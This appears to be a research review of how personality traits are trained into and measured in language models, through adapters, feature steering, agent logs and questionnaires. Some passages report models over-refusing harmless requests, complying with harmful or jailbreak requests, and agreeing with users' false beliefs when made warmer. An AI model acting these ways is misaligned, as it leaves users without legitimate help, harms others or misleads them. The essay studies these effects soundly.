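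This is one of the closer matches to human evidence. In the recordings of daily life, neurotic people complained more and expressed more anger and frustration. An impossible puzzle is a good test because it can provoke frustrated responses but also allows calm ones. It is also fairly different from the training prompts, which mostly ask for everyday advice.

The control adapter also changed frustration, so the size of the trait's own effect is uncertain. Frustration here also means frustrated wording, which the amplifier learned to produce. A developer would also want to know whether the calmer model keeps working on a hard but solvable problem, or admits sooner that an impossible one has no solution.

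### Harmful requests

In experiments by Baines and colleagues, suppressing agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. The word "agreeable" suggests the opposite, that a more agreeable model would do more of what users ask, including things it shouldn't.

The description of agreeableness used here includes both compliance and concern for others. Concern apparently outweighed compliance, as it did with the agreeable Teachers in the simulated Milgram experiment. The direction of the effect also fits human self-reports, in which people low in agreeableness say they break more rules. A developer who makes an assistant blunter to reduce flattery should therefore check its refusals afterwards.

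Amplifying agreeableness made the model resist jailbreaks better but also refuse more harmless requests. A general tendency to refuse explains both effects, while concern for others explains only the first, because refusing a harmless request protects nobody. The adapters that Merzouk and colleagues trained on questionnaire statements had the same two effects, so what is called "agreeableness" in these models may partly be caution.

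Combining two adapters produced behavior closer to what one would want from a kind and sensible assistant. The conscientiousness amplifier did little on its own, but combined with the agreeableness amplifier at suitable strengths, it reduced compliance with jailbreaks while adding few refusals of harmless requests. However, the researchers could choose the strengths after seeing how different settings performed, so the balance might be less favorable on new requests.

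### Wrongful apologies and warmth

Assistants sometimes apologize for a correct answer because the user objected to it, and agreeableness is a plausible cause. The agreeableness amplifier changed how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologized when the objection was wrong, but the control adapter changed the rate almost as much, so most of the change probably came from the training procedure.

Baines and colleagues suggest that the control's instruction to stay neutral may itself change how the model responds, or that another part of the procedure, such as fine-tuning the model on its own conversations, may be responsible. The control shows that the procedure has an effect but doesn't identify which part causes it.

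In a *Nature* paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned several language models to be warmer and more empathetic, which is close to the compassion facet of agreeableness. The warmer models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Training toward a colder style did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the loss was probably not caused by fine-tuning on new conversations alone.

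This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose agreeable model was more accurate than its disagreeable counterpart after supervised fine-tuning. The results differ because benchmark questions involve no user whose feelings a correct answer could hurt, whereas kindness and accuracy conflict when an upset user states a false belief. Accuracy tests of agreeable models should therefore include such conversations, because the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem in these models.

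Making models warmer led them to give in to users about facts, while making them more agreeable led them to resist users who wanted help with something harmful. A very agreeable person might do both, letting a friend's mistake pass but refusing to hurt a stranger. The prediction that "agreeable models comply more" is therefore too vague to test until the researcher specifies what the model would be complying with and who could be harmed.

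### Questionnaires and judges in 134 adapters

Ten adapters are too few to show much about how well questionnaire scores track behavior across trained models. A project from September 2026 trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, one per adjective, using a procedure adapted from *Open Character Training*. One hundred of the adjectives are standard Big Five markers, twenty per trait, with words for both the high and low ends. The project's website and draft write-up name no authors, and the draft still lists unfinished experiments, so its results deserve less weight than those of the signed studies.

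*Behaviour* (2026) compares each adapter's score on the 44-item BFI with Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of the model's answers to 24 open-ended prompts. Sonnet was not told which adapter had produced the answers.

| Trait | Correlation of questionnaire and judge |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .32 |
| Emotional stability | −.23 |
| Openness | .04 |
| Agreeableness | −.15 |

The −.23 for neuroticism shows weak agreement, because the questionnaire scored neuroticism and the judge scored its opposite. The −.15 for agreeableness is not statistically significant, so it is safer to read it as no relation than as a reversed one. This is still a poor result for a trait that developers often care about, because raising a model's agreeableness score with an adapter does not predict whether the judge will find the model more agreeable.

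A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content explains a good part of the failure. Before any training, the model averaged 4.64 on items describing the high end of a trait and 2.88 on the reversed items, where a consistent respondent should average about 1.36. The project's draft, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), reports that this tendency correlated .72 with neuroticism scores across the adapters. The questionnaire was therefore largely measuring how readily each adapter agreed.

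A questionnaire can also fail to separate adapters trained toward opposite adjectives. On the BFI's agreeableness scale, which runs to 1, adapters trained toward words such as "kind" averaged .918, while adapters trained toward their opposites averaged .942. TRAIT, the test based on everyday scenarios, separated the opposing groups in the right direction on all five traits, which suggests that the training worked and the BFI did not detect it.

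The judge ratings are also limited. They come from one model and 24 prompts, and about 59% of the responses across the project's collection stop mid-sentence because of a length limit. This is especially a problem for conscientiousness, because a cut-off response doesn't show whether the model would have finished the task properly.

The project also trained ten adapters on the trait descriptions from *Persona Cartography*, using a different model and its own prompts. All ten shifted their target trait in the intended direction, and eight shifted it more than any other trait. The next table gives each change as a percentage of the largest change the judge's scale allowed.

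| Trait | Amplifier | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +64 | −21 |
| Agreeableness | +60 | −36 |
| Conscientiousness | +35 | −48 |
| Emotional stability | +10 | −26 |
| Openness | +68 | −23 |

This partial replication is useful, although both studies rely on model judges and on descriptions that share vocabulary. Emotional stability was the hardest trait to raise, perhaps because an assistant that is already calm has few ways to show more calm.

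The draft also gives a possible reason why control adapters aren't neutral. The second stage of training, on the model's own reflections and conversations, pushed all 134 adapters partly in one common direction, whatever the adjective. When the project added this direction to the untrained model, the model switched from advising the user to speaking in the first person about its own feelings. If the same thing happened in *Persona Cartography*, it would have affected the control too. The project had planned to check this by training adapters without any trait, but had not reported the result.

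### Steering single features

Adapters change thousands or millions of weights at once. Zhang and colleagues instead tried changing just one internal feature of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B while it ran. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing.

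To find a feature for conscientiousness, they fed the model their 500 pairs of high-trait and low-trait reactions and looked for features active mostly on one side. The one they chose was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After another model had rewritten all the pairs in different words, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't depend on particular phrases. They then steered the model with

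$$h' = h + \alpha\,\phi\,w$$

where $h$ is the activations at one layer, $w$ the feature's direction, $\phi$ the largest value the feature had reached in normal text, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more conscientious and a negative one less.

On TRAIT's scenarios, the share of conscientious choices rose from 87.0% to 90.4% at the positive setting and fell to 82.9% at the negative one. Neuroticism changed more, rising from 21.2% to 44.1% at the positive setting and falling to 10.2% at the negative one. Openness hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues then used SocialEval, a benchmark of social scripts with correct answers, to test whether the same features affected social abilities. The table shows their published accuracy for conscientiousness, in percent.

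| Ability | Negative setting | No steering | Positive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 43.5 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| Ethical competence | 43.9 | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| Responsibility management | 44.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| Stress regulation | 47.2 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Capacity for trust | 49.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Capacity for optimism | 53.9 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| Self-reflection | 36.7 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Persuasion | 45.4 | 45.7 | 50.5 |
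| Anger management | 46.9 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Information processing | 47.1 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| Confidence regulation | 48.8 | 52.0 | 52.3 |

Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with human research, in which conscientious people are more responsible and self-controlled. But the negative setting lowered all eleven scores, including optimism and trust, which have no special connection to conscientiousness. The average fell by 7.4 points at the negative setting and rose by only 3.3 at the positive one, where seven of the eleven gains were smaller than 3 points. Pushing a model's activations away from their normal values can easily make it worse at everything, and the drop in all eleven scores looks much like that.

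Some evidence counts against damage. At the negative setting, 98.5% of the model's answers on TRAIT were coherent and followed the instructions, slightly more than without steering. Damage should also lower the scores whichever way the model is pushed. That happened with a cruder steering method that Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison, where conscientious choices fell from 87% to 72% in one direction and 76% in the other. Steering the single feature raised the scores in one direction and lowered them in the other.

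A third possibility is that the feature tracks something like the general quality of a response. That would explain why every ability changed with it, even if steering did no damage and the feature had little to do with conscientiousness. In the 134-adapter project, every direction that suppressed a trait also lowered the judge's ratings of both conscientiousness and intellect, possibly because less polished answers were rated lower on both.

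The results for agreeableness are more convincing because they include a trade-off. Pushing that feature down lowered anger management from 51.5% to 29.4%, but raised detail management from 50.0% to 53.7% and organizational skill from 54.5% to 63.6%. If steering had only damaged the model in general, no score should have risen. The pattern is also plausible in people, since a disagreeable person might lose their temper but still get the paperwork done. However, some of these scores are very uncertain. The published percentages for organizational skill all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 11, so the rise amounts to a single question.

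The conscientiousness figures may also reflect chance, because responsibility management seems to be measured with fewer than 60 questions. That gives the difference between two settings a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 12.5-point drop at the negative setting is therefore suggestive, and the 4.7-point rise at the positive setting could easily be noise.

The steering strength is also uncertain. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reports the same conscientiousness scores to four decimal places but gives the strength as ±5 instead of ±1, so one of the labels is presumably wrong. A strength of 1 matches the feature's highest value in normal text. A strength of 5 is five times that value, which would make damage to the model a much more plausible explanation.

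In 99.7% of the conscientious sentences where the feature was active, the full stop was among the words and punctuation marks that activated it most. Zhang and colleagues think the feature summarizes the meaning of the clause that has just ended. The large difference between conscientious and unconscientious reactions supports this interpretation, because both kinds end in full stops. But steering adds the feature to every word the model writes, not just at the ends of sentences, so its effect during steering may have little to do with what it does in normal text.

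*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises a similar concern about how researchers find steering directions. Steering worked in its tests of choices, advice and task behavior, which covered 3,200 scenarios. But directions taken from a model's responses were more likely than directions taken from its thoughts to change other traits as well. A response contains wording, tone and format as well as a decision, and a direction taken from it can pick up any of these.

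A fairly easy experiment could separate the explanations for the conscientiousness result. Researchers could steer with several unrelated features at the same strength and run the same social tests, along with arithmetic and other tasks that have little to do with conscientiousness. If an arbitrary feature lowers teamwork and responsibility by similar amounts, the drop comes from general damage to the model. If only the conscientiousness feature lowers them, and arithmetic stays the same, there is much stronger evidence that steering changed a trait.

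## Records of agents at work and traits derived from models

Staged tests show how a model behaves in situations designed to bring out a trait. Agents also leave detailed logs of ordinary tasks, such as repairing software or answering research questions, and these logs can reveal habits that nobody was testing for. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 such logs from 21 public benchmarks and derived traits directly from them. Other researchers still use questionnaires or staged tests but have replaced the Big Five with traits meant for language models.

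### From recorded runs to 79 features

Each log records a run as a series of steps, each containing the model's reasoning, message and commands. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the commands and returns the results. Zhao and colleagues removed runs that were too short or came from models outside their target group, then kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models, covering 12 types of task and 50 harnesses.

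They calculated 318 features for each run. Of these, 211 are what they call functional features, based on labels from another model (GPT-OSS-120B), which marked up to three behaviors in each of the 947,383 steps, using ten groups such as planning, retrieval, executing and reflection. The functional features describe how often each behavior occurs, which behaviors occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late. One is the probability that planning follows a step in which the agent evaluated something. The other 107 features are linguistic and come from a newer version of the word-counting program LIWC, which the researchers ran after removing code, file paths and web addresses.

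Models did different jobs in different harnesses, so a direct comparison would be unfair. For each feature, the researchers therefore fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained. They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and put what remained through three filters.

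| Filter | What the researchers calculated | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Agreement between random halves of a model's runs on the same type of task, with the Spearman-Brown correction | .70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Average correlation between models' scores on one type of task and their scores on another | .30 | 118 |
| Differences between models | Share of the variation between runs that lies between models | .10 | 79 |

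Zhao and colleagues based their second threshold on Mischel's work on people, requiring models to be at least as consistent across tasks as people usually are across situations. This is easier than it sounds, because each model's score averages many runs, while the classic human studies often compared single occasions.

The third threshold is low, although not far below the 16% to 26% found for people's momentary behavior. If only 10% of the variation in a feature lies between models, one run is weak evidence about a model, but the average of 30 runs has a reliability of .77 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

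Three quarters of the features failed at least one filter. Of the linguistic features, 45% passed every filter, compared with 15% of the functional ones, so how a model wrote distinguished it more reliably than how it worked. Labeling errors may explain part of this difference. GPT-OSS-120B, which labeled the steps, agreed only weakly with a person who labeled 56 of them (kappa = .30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-OSS-120B labeled 22 of those steps as planning, while the person labeled 11. For evaluation, which includes the checking expected of a conscientious agent, agreement was slightly worse than chance.

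### The six factors

Factor analysis reduced the functional features to two factors and the linguistic ones to four. The last two columns of the table show each factor's correlation with task success and with the model's release date.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini | .38 | .42 |
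| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano | .06 | −.24 |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex | .00 | −.36 |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus | −.31 | −.68 |
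| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | −.20 | −.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 | −.11 | −.06 |

To see whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues left out each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the whole analysis. The two functional factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The number of linguistic factors varied between three and six, and the absolutist factor was the least stable.

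Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, under its general name and its dated name, apparently because the researchers failed to merge the two. The duplication seems to provide an accidental reliability check. On five factors, the two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, with an average of 0.54, while two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1. On the absolutist factor, however, the two scores are 2.38 and −0.66, so an individual model's score on that factor means very little.

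Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness. OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, and a plan in the hidden part would be missing from the log. But the company's two open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, also scored low (−1.3 and −1.7), so hidden reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

Planfulness and task success correlate at .38, but newer models are more planful and presumably also more capable for other reasons. The correlation therefore doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planfulness directly aids task success.

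### Pairing the factors with the Big Five

Zhao and colleagues then compared the factors with models' answers to the BFI. They paired planful and deliberate with conscientiousness, responsible with agreeableness, and energetic with extraversion. Planful correlated .12 with conscientiousness, and energetic correlated .07 with extraversion. Responsible correlated −.20 with agreeableness, although the pairing predicts a positive correlation. None of these correlations is statistically significant.

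Across the 30 combinations of factor and trait, the average absolute correlation was .11. The published significance levels imply that about 65 models had BFI scores. With that many models, the average absolute correlation between unrelated scores would be about .10, so the overall result looks like noise.

The plausible range for the correlation of .07 is −.18 to .31, so it doesn't exclude a link as strong as the one in people, which Zhao and colleagues put at about .30. For "responsible" and agreeableness, the range is −.42 to .05, so a link as strong as the human one is unlikely.

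The pairs also don't match very well. The "Energetic" factor mostly reflects phrases such as "let me check", along with verbs, pronouns and some positive emotion words, rather than the outgoingness its name suggests. In people, extraversion correlates only .069 with positive emotion words, so the .07 in models is about what human word use would predict. A standard of .30 is therefore too high for the two linguistic pairs.

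The "responsible" factor measures cooperative wording. A model scores high by writing "we", "you" and "please", and low by writing "I" and expressing certainty. In the BFI-2, responsibility means meeting one's obligations, which this factor doesn't measure. As a measure of agreeableness, it lacks swearing and anger words, the best-supported markers in humans, probably because agents seldom use either while fixing software.

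Zhao and colleagues do not match the talkative factor to any Big Five trait, because it measures the form of sentences and not how much a model writes. A model that writes three grammatical sentences can score higher than one that writes ten pages of notes. This leaves extraversion without its most obvious behavior, talkativeness. The human evidence would match the factor to low openness. High-scoring models use many words about the present, many pronouns and few long words, all of which go with low openness in people. However, they also use articles often, which goes with high openness.

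Conscientiousness has the most plausible matches among the behavioral factors. Even so, the planful factor measures only stated plans, while the BFI covers both making plans and following through with them. An agent that states a new plan at every step and abandons each one would score high on this factor. The weak correlations may therefore partly reflect poor matches, and they are not strong evidence that models' self-descriptions are unrelated to their conduct.

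### What the logs add and what they lack

The main advantage of the logs is that the models weren't answering a personality test or acting in a scene written to bring out a trait. A model that has learned what a conscientious character says in a story about deadlines gets no cue to say it while repairing a program. The logs also cover many kinds of work, so researchers can separate a habit from a reaction to one task. Zhao and colleagues describe the runs as "in the wild", which slightly overstates it, because the runs come from benchmarks and an agent could still recognize that someone was testing its ability.

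The study's main limitation for judging trait training is that the researchers didn't change any model's traits. Models from different companies differ in size, age and training data at once, so the study can't identify what caused a difference in planfulness between them. The researchers also excluded task-specific fine-tuned models and unfinished versions, and no model in the final set had been trained toward a Big Five trait.

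A researcher could extend the method fairly easily by running a conscientiousness adapter, its control adapter and the original model on several types of task in the same harness, then comparing the features that passed the filters. Those features are good candidates because they are known to carry over between tasks. The easiest version would use only the linguistic features, but it might show only that the adapter had changed the model's style. Recording whether the agent reran the tests or restored a file it had moved would be more informative, but this requires reading the commands as well as the prose.

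### Four factors from one model's conversations

*Persona Cartography*, best known here for its trained adapters, also looked for traits that the Big Five might miss. Baines and colleagues generated 2,500 conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct talked with simulated users, combining 25 types of user with 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered 72 questions that each offered two options. Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors:

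- tone
- initiative
- didacticism, or a tendency to teach
- epistemic caution, or care about what one claims to know

The factors were internally consistent, with alphas of .72 to .87, and partly reappeared in other models.

The paper calls these behavioral factors, but the scores come from the model's answers to a questionnaire. Asking the questions after a conversation is better than asking them without one, because the model has something to answer about. But nobody checked the answers against what the model had done in those conversations.

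All the variation in the main analysis came from a single model, so the factors describe how that model's answers change with the user and the topic, much as a person's ratings of their own behavior change from hour to hour. They may not be the dimensions on which models differ from one another.

Baines and colleagues trained one adapter to amplify initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to suppress it. The amplifier raised the initiative score, while the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect. Both adapters lowered epistemic caution. This shows that developers can train toward a trait found in a model, but the study again measured the outcome with a questionnaire.

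### A questionnaire written for language models

One possible explanation for the weak links between self-report and behavior is that models describe themselves poorly on the BFI because its questions are about human lives. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and giving each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

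The answers formed five factors with alphas of at least .93. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model claims | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
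| Responsiveness | To adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | To stay in scope and withhold judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | To refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | To be original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | To add disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well, so the models they rated differed in ways an observer could see. The rated models' self-reports barely tracked those differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

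Verbosity is a partial exception, although the plausible range for its correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity correlated .35 with how often the model offered to do more, but only .12 with the number of words per response. A model's answers about verbosity may partly reflect its habit of adding unrequested extras, which is closer to an extravert's talkativeness than word count is.

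The responsiveness figures are a reason for caution about studies that rely on model judges. Self-reports agreed better with the model judges' ratings than with people's, even though all the raters scored the same kind of responses. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the agreement. Contreras suggests that the judges and the models that describe themselves share a learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference in agreement is only just significant (p = .04) and would not remain significant after correcting for tests of five factors.

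Contreras also gave the models the BFI. The alpha for extraversion was only .17, because models tended to agree with both the ordinary and the reversed items. If the extraversion scores in Zhao and colleagues' study were equally unreliable, a true correlation of .30 between extraversion and the energetic factor would appear as about .12.

### Temperament from staged behavior

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, mostly avoids self-report. The Model Temperament Index has four dimensions, which Jeong fixed before these tests, drawing on earlier multi-agent experiments and published research:

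- Reactivity is how much the output changes when irrelevant circumstances change.
- Compliance is how far the model gives way when an instruction or a user conflicts with its default.
- Sociality is how much effort it puts into the relationship without being asked.
- Resilience is how well its work holds up under overload, contradictions and false premises.

Jeong tested ten small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each test first checks whether the model can show a behavior, then whether it tends to. In the main compliance test, the model states an opinion and then faces five rounds of pressure, from polite disagreement to an attack on its competence. Gemma 2 gave in every time, while Qwen3, EXAONE 3.5 and Phi-4-mini never did.

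Giving way on opinions had no visible relation to following formatting instructions, with a correlation of .002 across nine models. It also differed from accepting false facts. Qwen3 never changed its opinion but was the most vulnerable to false premises, while Gemma 2 resisted them well. Nine models are too few to show that two behaviors are independent, since the plausible range for the correlation runs from about −.66 to .66. But the individual cases show that one "compliance" score can hide opposite tendencies, which matters to anyone testing an agreeable model.

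Jeong also compared the temperament profiles with how four of the models had played games such as poker and the Trust Game. Jeong counts all four as matches but describes this evidence as "narrative and post hoc". One model counts as a match because it played in the most average way. The only numerical comparison involving cooperation in the Trust Game found a correlation of −.12 with sociality, and four models are too few to show whether the two are related.

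### Whether the new traits predict behavior better

None of these studies directly compares its new traits with the Big Five as predictors of the same behavior. Contreras comes closest, with BFI scores, new factor scores and behavior ratings for the same 25 models. But the paper reports only how the BFI relates to the new factors, not how well the BFI predicts the ratings. Jeong argues that self-reported agreeableness would not predict which models give way under pressure, but didn't give the models a questionnaire to test this. *Persona Cartography* does not test its four factors against behavior.

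Across studies, the new traits show little advantage over the Big Five. Contreras's average correlation of .09 is about as low as the matched Big Five correlations in Zhao and colleagues' logs, although the behaviors and models differ. Only the result for verbosity suggests an advantage, and a correlation across 25 models must reach about .40 to be significant. Replacing human vocabulary therefore hasn't solved the problem of weak correlations with behavior, at least for self-report.

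A fair comparison would give both questionnaires to the models in the logs and test which one better predicts how they behaved at work. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, and the logs cover 80. Before seeing the results, the researcher would have to choose which behaviors match each trait, such as unrequested offers of further help for verbosity and extraversion.

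Past behavior predicted how agents acted better than either kind of questionnaire did. Among the features that passed Zhao and colleagues' filters, models' scores on one type of task correlated between .30 and .73 with their scores on another. How often an agent reflected on its own work, for example, correlated .71 across task types. The filters selected for consistency, so these figures overstate how predictable agents are in general. But for a behavior that passes the filters, a developer can learn more from logs of other tasks than from asking the model about itself.

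## Why a match or mismatch is weak proof of a trained trait

Suppose training made a model as conscientious as a person with the highest possible questionnaire score. If the trait and the behavior correlate at .20, such a person does better than average on a single conscientious act about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for someone of average conscientiousness. One good result therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the trait by only 1.3 (66 divided by 50), and one poor result multiplies them by 0.7 (34 divided by 50). Seven good results and three poor ones on ten unrelated tasks would slightly more than double the odds.

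Even this calculation assumes that a correlation found in people carries over to models, which is doubtful for several reasons.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

The human correlation between extraversion and talking comes from comparing many people. Many model studies instead run one model repeatedly with different temperatures, random seeds or prompts, then correlate its scores with its behavior across the runs. These two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people are often more accurate on a test, but a person who tries to speed up makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance always went together across people, but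 were unrelated or even opposed within some individuals.

*Statistics is not measurement* calls the inference from groups to individuals the "ergodic fallacy" and argues that differences between people reveal nothing about changes within one person. That seems too strong, since the two sometimes follow the same pattern, but researchers need to check whether they do in each case.

A regression can separate the two levels. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* used

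$$y_{m,i} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{within}}(x_{m,i} - \bar{x}_m) + \beta_{\text{between}}\,\bar{x}_m + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

where $x_{m,i}$ is the trait score of model $m$ in run $i$, $\bar{x}_m$ is that model's average score and $y_{m,i}$ is its behavior. The within slope shows whether a model behaves differently in runs where it scores higher than usual. The between slope shows whether models with higher average scores behave differently on average.

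The within-model slope was no more than .05 from zero for all eight pairings of a Big Five trait with a task. The between-model slope across the 11 models was .63 for neuroticism and caution in the card game and .68 for conscientiousness in the confidence task, though the second was not significant.

Noise may partly explain the near-zero slopes, at least for openness. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire in a new conversation with the same temperature, seed and system prompt, the two sets of openness scores correlated only .01, so a high score in one run didn't reflect a stable difference in openness. Giving the models characters to play raised that correlation to .61, but Big Five scores still didn't predict behavior within a model, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

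Comparing whole models avoids this problem but leaves few cases. With $n$ models, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of the t distribution (2.23 for 12 models). Han and colleagues compared 12 models, Contreras compared 25, and the agent logs that Zhao and colleagues analyzed cover 80. The table shows what samples of these sizes can detect.

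| Independent cases | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of .20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | .58 | 9% |
| 25 | .40 | 16% |
| 80 | .22 | 43% |
| 194 | .14 | 80% |

A study of 12 models would fail to detect a true correlation of .20 about nine times in ten. If it did find a significant correlation in the right direction, the estimate would be almost three times the true value.

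More runs per model don't solve this. Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because this makes the results look far more precise than they are. The effective number of observations in $k$ runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike repeated runs are. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values in a system called JEV, found an intraclass correlation of .997 over 30 calls. At that value, 30 calls are worth barely more than one. The study therefore treated its 12 matched personas, not the calls, as its cases. Contreras similarly gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15 in the factor analysis, so that every model counted once.

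A model may not be the right unit of analysis either. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a new individual. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) supports the first view, because repeated runs of one model varied much less than runs of different models.

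A developer may only want to know whether training changed one particular model, not how traits and behavior correlate across models. That is a good reason to run an experiment comparing the trained model with a suitable control. The human correlation would then only suggest the direction and rough size of the change to expect.

### Patterns learned from descriptions of people

Language models are trained on many descriptions of outgoing people and careful people. Training a model to be conscientious may make it play a familiar character, checking figures twice because such characters usually do. Lin calls this kind of problem mechanistic substitution, in which the model produces the expected output through a process other than the one the test assumes. Using a tool log instead of a judge removes any stereotypes the judge shares with the model, but the model's behavior can still follow stereotypes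 it learned in training.

However, a habit's origin doesn't determine whether it is real. People also learn from parents, teachers and stories how a reliable person behaves. If a model keeps checking its work in jobs unlike any it has read about, it has what an outside observer would call a disposition. Behavioral tests can't show much more than such a disposition, and a developer who wants careful work rarely needs more.

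Researchers can test whether the pattern extends from situations that stories often describe, such as a looming deadline, to unfamiliar ones, such as comparing two machine-generated inventories. A broad disposition should show in both, while a learned script should be weaker in the unfamiliar ones.

As with judged text, it also helps to look at correlates that few people would expect, such as neurotic people expressing affection more often. A researcher could ask people which behaviors they associate with each trait, much as Funder and Sneed did, then check whether the trained model's behavior matches those beliefs or the measured correlates. A model that matches the beliefs could still be a useful assistant, but the human data would be a poor guide to its other behavior.

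### Traits that may not hold together in models

The Big Five are useful because they group behaviors that tend to occur together in people. Someone who persists with dull work is also likely to be fairly dependable, so observing one behavior helps predict the other. If the same behaviors don't occur together in models, a match on one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 personas. No model's answers fell into the five groups found in people. For GPT-4, the fit index of a five-factor model was at most .58. A good fit is .95 or more, though this standard is demanding, since people reached only .71 on a similar questionnaire. Internal consistency did not reveal the problem, as Llama 2's alpha was .94 when it could see its earlier answers, higher than the .87 for people.

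The personas significantly weaken this experiment because they consisted of statements such as "I love to hike", which describe hobbies and jobs more than temperament. If 100 characters barely differ in conscientiousness, their answers can't reveal a conscientiousness factor. All three models are also several years old.

Newer evidence points the same way without relying on personas. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. They assume that an answer reflects both the trait, $\theta$, and a general lean toward one end of the scale, $b$. On a scale with midpoint $m$, the average answer is then $\theta + b$ for ordinary items and $2m - \theta + b$ for reversed ones. If the trait and the lean are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents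 is

$$\text{Cov}(\bar{R}_{\text{ordinary}}, \bar{R}_{\text{reversed}}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the lean and the trait. The covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in the lean. Among 20,993 people, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −.69 to −.82 across the five traits. Among the models, they ranged from .61 to .81. By Meyer and colleagues' estimate, the lean accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

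A mismatch can occur even when training worked, because a trait may not group the same behaviors in a model as it does in people. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes that the Big Five came from the study of human language and that the same dimensions are not guaranteed to exist in systems that predict text. For example, training toward conscientiousness might make a model check its work more often without making it follow rules more reliably. A researcher who tested only rule-following would then wrongly conclude that the training had done nothing.

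These findings don't rule out effective trait training. Meyer and colleagues studied general-purpose assistants, which may differ little in personality because their developers want similar behavior from them. Deliberate training could produce much larger differences.

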